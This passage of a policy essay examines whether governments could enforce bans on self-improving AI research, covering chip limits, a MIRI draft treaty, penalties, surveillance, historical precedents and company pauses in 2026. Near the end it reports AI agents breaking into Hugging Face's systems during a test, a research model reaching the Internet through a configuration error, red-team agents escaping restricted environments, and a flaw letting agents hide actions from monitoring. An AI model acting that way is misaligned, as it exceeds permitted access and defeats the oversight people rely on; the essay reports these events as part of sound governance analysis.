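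Barnett, who also works at MIRI, treats this erosion as one of the main ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers it almost impossible to reverse, because a government can seize chips but can't make people forget a method. The responses he discusses are lowering the training threshold, inspecting smaller clusters and restricting research, which governments would probably need to do if a halt lasted more than a few months. Barnett accepts that if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, controlling chips would probably be infeasible.

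For now, Barnett recommends much milder measures. Governments should track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring devices, find out what new models can do, and talk to one another. He chose these measures because they cost little and keep the option of a halt open. None of them slows algorithmic progress, so a government that followed all of his advice would still have less time each year before its thresholds stopped working. Barnett wants governments to act early because, he says, nobody can identify the point of no return in advance.

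### Banning the research itself

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, therefore restricts research as well as training. It would limit work on training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also limit work on training methods meant to escape monitoring, and on improvements to AI chips or their manufacture. An international office would decide which work to allow under supervision and which to ban. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

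The boundary is hard to draw for small experiments. An 11% saving like Karpathy's is not a dramatic reduction in cost, but ten such savings, each built on the last, would make training about three times cheaper, which is a year's progress at the historical rate. Scher and colleagues name this accumulation as the first danger of continued research, so their office would presumably have to forbid improvements that look trivial individually.

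The Darwin Gödel Machine is a harder case because it changes no training method. The rule's wording seems to leave it out, but the commentary on the draft says the ban must also cover better ways of running finished models. General tools such as OpenEvolve raise the problem Samantha Atkins noticed in 2000: the same program can speed up a website or the training of an AI.

Publication would be the easiest part to control. Journals, conferences and funding bodies are public, and Scher and colleagues think most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Without publication, people working in secret would also have to repeat each other's discoveries. A project like autoresearch@home depends on sharing results with strangers, so a ban would force it to stop or continue in small private groups.

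American law offers some precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it. The United States has also issued secrecy orders on patents, and until 1996 it treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025), a talk on an earlier version of the draft, concedes that the courts have never settled whether such restrictions are constitutional. The government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to print the design of the hydrogen bomb before any higher court could rule. The encryption controls are also an awkward precedent because they applied to software, as AI controls would, and strong encryption spread around the world while they were still in force.

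Hiring is easier to monitor than code because so few people do leading research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview former AI researchers, check where they work and place auditors in companies whose work resembles banned research. Governments could also pay former researchers to do other work. A centre founded in 1994 did this for Soviet weapons scientists, who might otherwise have sold their skills abroad.

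These methods might expose a secret programme that recruited hundreds of well-known researchers, but would be much less likely to expose three people with a new idea. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with common hardware could develop an alternative kind of AI. In his talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's big question marks.

Code is harder to verify than chips because it has almost no physical presence. The 630 lines of autoresearch would fit on about a dozen printed pages, and anyone can copy or encrypt them in a moment. Even a country that shows inspectors all the chips it has declared can't prove that nobody there has had a forbidden idea. Brian Atkins pointed out in 2000 that the authorities also could not read every line of code.

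Regulators could look for the results of illegal experiments instead of the experiments themselves. If an approved training run used a method missing from the official list, that would be evidence of illegal research. Such checks would limit how openly a discoverer could use a new method, but would not stop someone from using it on an unregistered cluster.

### Who supplies the models

All the recent small experiments depended on a very large language model that somebody else had trained. The Darwin Gödel Machine used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and AlphaEvolve uses Gemini. If only a few companies could supply good enough models, they could refuse requests to do AI research, or report them. Leitl had no such point of control in 2000, when a programmer would have written a self-improving program from scratch.

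Published models weaken this control. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that a few are enough to run it. He puts the largest open models at about one terabyte. The biggest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered could have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold one of these models with little room left for experiments. A smaller or compressed model would leave more room. The Darwin Gödel Machine mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, and developers have since published considerably stronger models. Anyone who has downloaded one can repeat that kind of experiment without a supplier's permission.

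Authorities couldn't recall published models, and they might not be able to recall unpublished ones either. Developers make many copies of a model during ordinary training, and according to Barnett, proving that someone has deleted them all is an unsolved problem.

Controlling access would therefore protect only the lead that unpublished models have over published ones. That lead could matter a great deal if only the best models can do useful research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence very far by themselves, so their draft lets people keep using them. Anthropic's figures for 2026 make that judgement less certain, at least for the leading models.

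Once models can do most of the research, knowing where a few thousand scientists work no longer helps much. Inspectors would have to know what people are asking models to do on every machine large enough to run one. Scher called this a much harder problem, and gave it as a reason to agree on a treaty before AI systems take over the research.

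## Penalties, surveillance and the use of force

Detecting a violation deters people only if something happens to the violator afterwards. In its simplest form:

expected penalty = chance of discovery × chance of punishment once discovered × size of the penalty

If the authorities discover one illegal project in ten and punish half of those, a fine of $100 million deters about as much as a certain fine of $5 million, which is about a sixth of the $31 million hardware cost of the project in Rahman's simulation. Heavier penalties can partly make up for weak detection, but only against people who weigh the expected penalty. Someone who expects superintelligence to save the world, or to give them control of it, may ignore any penalty.

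### Prosecuting people

Scher and colleagues would leave each country to punish individuals. Every member state would have an agency that tells researchers which topics are off limits and penalises those who continue to work on them. The penalties would have to be proportionate but severe enough to deter. The 1946 American law on atomic secrets, which they cite as a precedent, provides for fines and prison. They also suggest that states could explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity, an offence tried by the International Criminal Court, to which neither the United States nor China belongs.

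Prosecutors could prove an illegal training run with purchase records, the machines themselves and testimony. Police could also pose as chip dealers, which might catch a group before it had built anything. Illegal research is harder to prosecute fairly because the definition of it would change. The head of the draft treaty's technical body could impose a new definition immediately for 30 days, so a researcher could break the law by continuing work that was legal a week earlier. The draft offers some protection, since each country would provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

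### Taking away chips

Companies have more to lose from a cut in their chip supply. Under the draft, every transfer of AI chips would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and a country that broke the rules might have to give up hardware.

If inspectors could not get enough assurance that a data centre was obeying the rules, its operator would have to switch the chips off until they had it. This is a very low standard of proof, because inspectors would not have to show that the data centre had done anything illegal. Without this rule, a company could gain by obstructing inspectors. But mistakes in applying it would harm lawful customers. For example, a broken camera or a dispute over access could shut down a service that hospitals use.

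Scher and colleagues also mention, but do not adopt, a system in which the United States and China could permanently disable each other's chips. This would make breaking the treaty much less attractive, but it would also create a single target for anyone who wanted to cripple both countries' AI services, including an intruder who stole the controls.

These threats work on companies that need a steady supply of registered chips, but a group with a hidden cluster already has the hardware it needs.

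### Sanctions and force against states

A government that suspected another of a violation could request a challenge inspection. The treaty's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would have to agree by consensus, and the host would then have 24 hours to open the site. Read literally, this lets either power block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, is stricter because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it, but no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

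The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year. Random visits would almost never find a project as small as Rahman's 540-chip case, so inspectors would have to save the 20 inspections for when they had good tips.

If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips. Sanctions can impose heavy costs without changing a government's mind, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge in the case of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons. Smugglers also get around chip bans, as the smuggling into China showed.

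Sanctions are also slow. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and match GPT-5's training compute in about a week. A government that openly seized its own data centres could therefore finish a large run before sanctions had any effect.

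For such cases the draft permits "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Yudkowsky had argued in his 2023 *Time* article that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Under the draft, except in an emergency, force would be a last resort after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

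Any member state could act alone on "credible evidence", a phrase the draft does not define, and the Executive Council would review the attack only afterwards. Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. The Charter refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far it allows a state to strike first.

Precedents for using force include the Stuxnet program, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They show that governments will use force against a technology they fear. But the attackers knew where the main sites were, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. The two countries most able to build superintelligence both have nuclear weapons, so using force against either could start a nuclear war. The draft asks members not to treat a measured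 strike as a provocation, but a government under attack might do so anyway.

### When inspectors find one small site

Rahman's 540-chip project would be spread across about 34 sites, none with more hardware than the draft lets people keep unregistered. An inspector at any one site would see a legal cluster, because only its work with the other 33 would be illegal.

Suppose 20,000 H100-equivalents remained outside the register, in 1,250 clusters of 16. If 34 of those clusters belonged to the project, a cluster found at random would have a 2.7% chance of being part of it. The others would belong to universities, small companies and people who had done nothing wrong.

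Proof that a site took part would not show who was in charge. The owner might have rented the machines to a stranger, an intruder might have taken them over, or a foreign government might be paying for everything through a local company. The draft makes each country responsible for whatever part of a project takes place on its territory, even if a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. This closes an obvious gap, but it could expose an innocent government to accusations over a few machines in an office.

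The sensible response to one small site is a police search, followed by an investigation of its purchases and contacts. Military force makes sense only if the host government is protecting the project, and one site is little evidence of that. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. They did so after years of inspections and intelligence work, on a kind of programme much more visible than a small AI site.

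### The cost in liberty

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence would put perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They also note that governments already station inspectors in nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses. Their main reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away or impossible, enforcement would burden people without preventing any harm.

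Milton Mueller, who studies Internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, raises a more basic objection in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025). He argues that what people call AI grew out of a digital ecosystem of computers, networks, data and software that has been developing for decades. On this view, regulators cannot isolate AI from that ecosystem, so governing AI as a whole would mean controlling computing in general.

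Mueller's argument is strong against rules that define AI by what a program does, as Samantha Atkins's objection to Leitl's rule showed. It is weaker against a limit on large training runs, because those need specialised chips that few people own.

In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, security researcher Muhammad Amir argues that nuclear arms control is a good model for AI rules but not for enforcing them, because data, algorithms, computing and talent are spread across the world economy. He notes that Huawei had an advanced Chinese-made chip within a year of tighter American controls. But Huawei supplied only a small share of the world's AI chips in 2025, so the controls left China far behind even though they did not stop it.

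The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for accepting far more surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been useful or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys civilisation by default. He argues that if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials, someone among billions of people would have destroyed a city, and punishing that person afterwards would not have saved it.

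Bostrom argues that people in such a world could be safe only if governments could stop almost anyone from carrying out forbidden activities. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, monitored by software and human officers. He doesn't claim that a black ball exists, and he warns that the same system could support a tyranny.

In a 2008 book that Nick Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan warned that fear of other catastrophes could lead people into a totalitarian world government, which might last indefinitely because no rival state would remain to undermine it. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Bostrom, objected in 2021 that almost any measure can seem justified to someone who believes humanity's whole future is at stake. Mass surveillance would also produce many mistakes. If software watched eight billion people and wrongly flagged one in a million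 each day, officers would have 8,000 innocent suspects daily.

Bostrom's argument applies to self-improving AI only if ordinary people could build a dangerous version with ordinary equipment. If the work needs thousands of specialised chips, governments can monitor those chips instead of the whole population.

### How many owners a limit affects

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because individuals rarely own that many. In his 2025 talk, when the draft limit was still eight, Scher said the owners were mostly companies and the treaty was not about gaming cards.

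Nobody has published a count of the owners, but we can estimate a rough ceiling. The five largest owners have 71% of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. If everyone else kept their 5.8 million in clusters of 16, they would have about 360,000 clusters. The real number must be much lower because many of those chips are in far larger clusters.

A limit that reached home computers would affect far more people. The world already had 603 million personal computers in 2001, more than 1,600 times that ceiling. Inspectors would also have to enter homes instead of business premises.

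Better algorithms would push the limit in that direction. The table shows how long it would take for less hardware to match what sixteen H100s can do today. A tenth of an H100 is very roughly equivalent to a mid-range gaming card.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until one H100 is enough | Years until a tenth of an H100 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12-fold | 24 | 45 |
| 1.5-fold | 7 | 13 |
| 3-fold | 2.5 | 4.6 |

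At the historical threefold rate, a government would have to start monitoring gaming computers within five years to keep the same protection. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They would rather limit the freedom of thousands of researchers than monitor hundreds of millions of homes. If the research ban failed, they would have to accept either weaker protection or the surveillance they reject.

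### Monitoring that reveals little about lawful work

Above the limit, inspectors can learn a good deal from how much computing each customer uses. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's code or data, and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 10²² FLOP takes about 2,800 H100-hours and 10²⁴ takes about 280,000. A customer far below these figures would attract no attention.

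A meter inside the chip could do the same for privately owned machines. In one design that Ansari reviews, about 10,000 tiny security circuits on each chip would jointly enforce an allowance of operations, taking up less than 1% of an H100's area. Another design puts a supervising processor in a sealed case, where it could enforce more detailed rules. But that processor would have access to every instruction and all the data passing through the chip, so owners would have to trust whoever controlled it. Neither design has a working prototype.

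For sites that handle secrets, Scher and colleagues would rely more on automatic checks and less on foreign inspectors. Inspectors who reviewed training data would be supervised and could not take storage devices away. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors weighed and sometimes X-rayed vehicles leaving a former missile factory but did not enter the factory. Inspectors could likewise measure a data centre's electricity use and network traffic from outside, though this would reveal less about what its chips were doing than an inspection inside would.

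All these methods measure how much computing people do, and most reveal little about its purpose. They suit a ban on large training runs, but not a ban on small self-improvement experiments, which can use as little computing as a student's project. To tell such an experiment from a student's project, somebody would have to read people's code or their instructions to AI agents, which this kind of monitoring is meant to avoid.

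### What governments have done so far

Governments have enforced much less than any of this. According to Ansari, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on developers' figures for training compute, and none has an independent technical way to check them. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models only when developers agree. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* reports that President Trump signed an order in early June 2026 that allowed officials to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release but let developers decline.

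Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the American government used compulsion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to them, anywhere in the world, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carries a report by Bloomberg journalists who saw a copy. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction.

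The event is well documented. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's public statement on his blog the next day. In it, the company says that it received the order at 5:21 p.m. and that the order also covered its own foreign employees (Willison, 2026).

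Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic said it had to cut off everyone to be sure of complying. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. They had lasted 18 days.

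The suspension shows how quickly a government can control a central provider. One letter was enough to remove two models within hours, without inspectors or force. Anthropic had a known address, controlled access to its models and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had strong reasons to obey.

It also shows how little proof a government may offer. Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The company said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow one, and that other public models could find the same software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. There is no evidence that this dispute led to the June order, but outsiders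 couldn't rule it out because the government hadn't stated its reasons. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Amir sees the suspension as evidence that no single regulator can command AI. It supports him on one point, since blocking two models did not remove abilities that rival models shared. But it provides almost no evidence about whether a government could stop work on scattered machines, because Lutnick restricted access to finished models that one company controlled. He didn't have to find hidden chips or prove that separate owners were working together.

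An agent that depended on Fable 5 to rewrite its own tools would have lost access to the model that Friday evening. Its owner could have switched the same night to another company's model, or to a published model on his own hardware, and Lutnick's letter would not have applied to either.

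## Whether an incomplete ban is worth having

Some self-improvement experiments would escape any ban that governments could enforce. A group could run them on a few chips that inspectors never find, or with a published model that no company can withdraw. A ban could still be worthwhile if it made a disaster much less likely. Whether it would depends largely on who would obey it and how dangerous the remaining experiments would be.

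### Leitl's case for fewer experiments

In March 2002 Leitl described his aim as "reducing the number of potential nuclei" during a period when humanity was vulnerable. The nuclei were experiments from which a runaway AI could grow, as a crystal grows from a nucleus. He never promised to stop every experiment. That June he added that people could also influence the strength of the feedback driving the growth.

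His reasoning about numbers fits the formula for the chance that a secret project leaks:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In this table, n is the number of experiments, p is the chance that a given experiment causes a disaster, and P is the chance of at least one disaster. The numbers are invented because nobody knows the real value of p.

| Experiments (n) | Chance of disaster in each (p) | Chance of at least one disaster (P) |
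|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Almost 100% |

The first two rows show Leitl's case. A ban that misses a tenth of the experiments is very leaky, but it cuts the risk from 63% to 9.5%.

The last two rows show when his case fails. If one experiment in a hundred ends in disaster, stopping 90% of them barely lowers the risk. To bring the risk down to about 10%, the authorities would have to stop all but ten of the 10,000. People may therefore disagree about whether an incomplete ban is useful because they disagree about p. Scher and colleagues think a single breach could be fatal, so they need a much tighter ban than Leitl did.

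The length of the dangerous period also matters, because n keeps growing until it ends. If people would otherwise run 1,000 experiments a year, a ban that cuts this to 100 a year keeps the total to 1,000 over ten years. After a hundred years, the total would reach 10,000, the same as ten years without a ban, and the benefit would be gone. Leitl needed the period to end, so he wanted people to work on uploading in the meantime.

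Yudkowsky complained that Leitl had not connected his variables to anything in the real world, and that criticism is still fair. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days, and it would make no sense to count each one the same as training a new leading model. The formula also treats experiments as independent, but researchers copy each other's methods. If somebody publishes a dangerous technique, p rises for everyone who reads it. A ban on publication could therefore reduce p as well as n.

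### Who would stop first

In June 2002, Yudkowsky objected that a slowdown would stop universities before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states, leaving the work to the people he trusted least.

The third row of the table illustrates his argument. The ban has cut the experiments from 10,000 to 1,000, but each remaining experiment is ten times as dangerous, so the risk is back at 63%. Likewise, a ban that halves the number of experiments does not reduce the risk if p doubles.

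However, the argument needs more than the claim that careful people stop first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that careful groups run 9,000 of the 10,000 experiments, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster, and careless groups run the other 1,000, each with a 1 in 1,800 chance. The total risk is about 63%. If the ban stops only the careful groups, the average experiment becomes more than five times as dangerous, but the total risk still falls to 43% because the careful groups' experiments carried some risk too.

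The ban would backfire only if it made the careless groups more dangerous. In this example, making them about 1.8 times as dangerous would cancel the benefit. That could easily happen if they worked in secret, without outside reviewers or new safety research from the careful groups. On the other hand, they would have less money, fewer chips and fewer published methods, which might make them less likely to build anything powerful. Nobody has measured either effect.

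Yudkowsky also had a reason that the formula leaves out. He thought humanity would either make a successful transition to superhuman intelligence or go extinct, and he hoped a careful group would bring about the transition. Stopping that group would then remove the best chance of ending the danger. This argument became much weaker when he concluded that nobody was on course to build a safe AI.

The order he predicted also depends on what the ban covers. Universities have too few chips to train leading models, so a limit on large training runs would affect the biggest companies first. A ban on experiments that fit on one chip would work more as he feared, because public institutions would probably obey while private groups could continue without being detected.

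### Vinge's argument from competition

The novelist Vernor Vinge had already argued in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that nobody could prevent superhuman AI, because progress towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage, he wrote, that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also expected competition to defeat safety rules built into an AI, since rules strict enough to work would leave it less able than its unrestricted rivals.

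His argument is persuasive partly because the advantage comes in small steps. A company could pursue self-improving AI just to make training cost 11% less, and then another 11% less, without anyone wanting a runaway superintelligence.

Vinge explained why people would want to break a ban, but not how they would get the chips and staff. The "someone else" who gets there first might do so twenty years later than open research would have. A ban also removes part of the reward, because a secret laboratory could not sell shares to the public. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion that way in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A military programme doesn't need shareholders, so Vinge's argument is much stronger for governments than for companies.

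It also assumes that being first is an advantage. If two governments both believed that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, neither would expect to gain by winning the race. If only one believed it, the other would still have a reason to cheat.

Others accept that competition limits what a ban can do, but argue that a delay is valuable if people use it to make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In Leitl's formula, if a delay gave researchers time to reduce p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the world could run all 10,000 experiments with a total risk of 9.5%, the same as if a ban had stopped 90% of them at the original p.

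According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants companies to use the time to fix weaknesses in how they monitor and contain AI. They would also study how to keep models' behaviour safe, how to understand what happens inside them, and how to test models that may evade tests.

People disagree about how long this would take. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, he thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he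 would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The question is useful because better verification could address only the first of Amodei's reasons.

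### Four earlier bans

People on both sides often compare an AI ban with earlier bans. These comparisons are most useful when they account for how visible the banned activity was, how scarce its inputs were, and how much people could gain by cheating.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. Berg later wrote that scientists had universally observed the moratorium. It lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

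This was an easy ban to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the necessary enzymes were hard to get, most researchers depended on public money and wanted to publish, and the wait was only seven months. Compliance was less complete once there was a commercial prize. Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* in 1977 that a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene had used a piece of carrier DNA before the National Institutes of Health had certified it. The violation became public within months, but it happened in a well-known university laboratory, where it was hard to keep secret.

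Drug prohibition is much harder to enforce because the inputs are common and every sale brings in money. Even so, prohibition can reduce the activity. Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991) that American drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level when the ban on alcohol began in 1920, then recovered to between 60 and 70% within several years. If a ban on AI experiments worked as poorly and 6,500 of the 10,000 experiments in Leitl's formula still took place, the risk would fall from 63% to 48%, which is a real reduction but a small one for the large police effort involved.

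A ban on small AI experiments would share some of these problems, because the inputs are common and people can work at home. But a bootlegger needed customers, who could inform on him, while someone improving an AI in secret can work without any.

In 2000, CYMM drew a comparison with computer viruses, a kind of malware (harmful software) that an author can keep hidden until its release. Laws against malware have existed since the 1980s, yet by the early 2020s the German testing institute AV-TEST was recording more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. Most of these are automatic variations on older programs, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people write malware, and nobody knows how much there would be without the laws. Still, this discouraging comparison is the closest one for an agent that rewrites its own tools on a home computer.

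Malware authors know roughly what they are trying to make and can test it easily, whereas anyone trying to build a superintelligence would be looking for something that nobody has made. The world has survived millions of malicious programs because people can repair most of the damage, but they may not be able to do that after a runaway AI.

Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. They require enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and expensive plants can produce. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. His warning was not a careful forecast, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't fully explain the difference, because American allies also had less need for their own weapons. The treaty's inspectors also failed to detect a secret enrichment programme in Iraq, a member of the treaty, until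 after the Gulf War of 1991, even though part of it was at a site they had regularly visited.

| Ban | Visibility | Inputs | Gain from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | High | Fairly scarce | Small, because the wait was short | No known violation |
| Alcohol prohibition | Fairly low | Common | Immediate profit | Drinking fell, then partly recovered |
| Laws against malware | Low until release | An ordinary computer | Profit or fame | No obvious reduction |
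| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Fairly high | Very scarce | Great for a few states | Few new nuclear states |

Large training runs are most like nuclear programmes, since they need many specialised chips that few companies can make. But a country can use AI chips for ordinary business and later use the same chips to break the rules, whereas highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses. The gain from cheating could also be larger. A country that gets nuclear weapons second can still deter the first, while many people expect the first country with superintelligence to keep its lead.

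### The pauses of 2026

Leading AI companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026, although no law required it. But in February Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the competitive pressure Vinge described, and nobody had the authority to hold Anthropic to its original promise.

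By July many people inside the companies wanted to reduce the pressure. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They said that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that the world lacked "the technical and governance tools" to slow everyone down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a pause.

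During a test the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's August report, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September, Amodei published his call for slower progress. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

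OpenAI paused again later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the Internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. According to its account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live Internet through previously unknown software flaws, which the company repaired before restarting. So even 11 days gave OpenAI time for useful safety work.

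Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word for much of this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told both organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

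On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to research how to make later models more capable. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

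Based on his modelling, Lifland estimates that the delay to pre-training would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, which Amodei acknowledged in his notes, according to UA.News. If Lifland is roughly right, a ban that stopped large training runs but allowed smaller experiments would delay dangerous capabilities by much less than its own length.

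He expects more from the waiting periods. If companies kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, he estimates that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

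The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the level of ability he fears. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to only 84 days.

A waiting period is also harder to check than a delay to pre-training. Inspectors could see from a cluster's records whether a large run had started, but to enforce a waiting period they would have to know what engineers were asking the new model to do. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised. Mowshowitz says the companies have not fully delivered this because they want to protect trade secrets.

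These pauses are good evidence that a known company can stop its largest jobs within days and restart them later without collapsing, so it would be technically possible to comply with an order to halt the largest training runs. But the companies chose what to stop and when to resume, so the pauses provide little evidence about a company that wants to keep going and none about a hidden cluster. Even acting together, all the leading companies could not have reduced the number of experiments that other people were running on their own chips.

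They also bear on Yudkowsky's argument about who stops first. A voluntary pause stops only the companies that agree to it, and OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, want common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster rivals. Amodei wants a law because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports. A national law could keep careful companies from losing out to domestic rivals, but it might still give other countries an advantage.

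### Washington and Beijing

The Business Times reported that Democratic victories in the November midterm elections and growing public concern had made Congress more likely to pass some kind of AI safety law. Amodei's proposal would let the government block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and so temporarily stop particular projects without banning the whole field.

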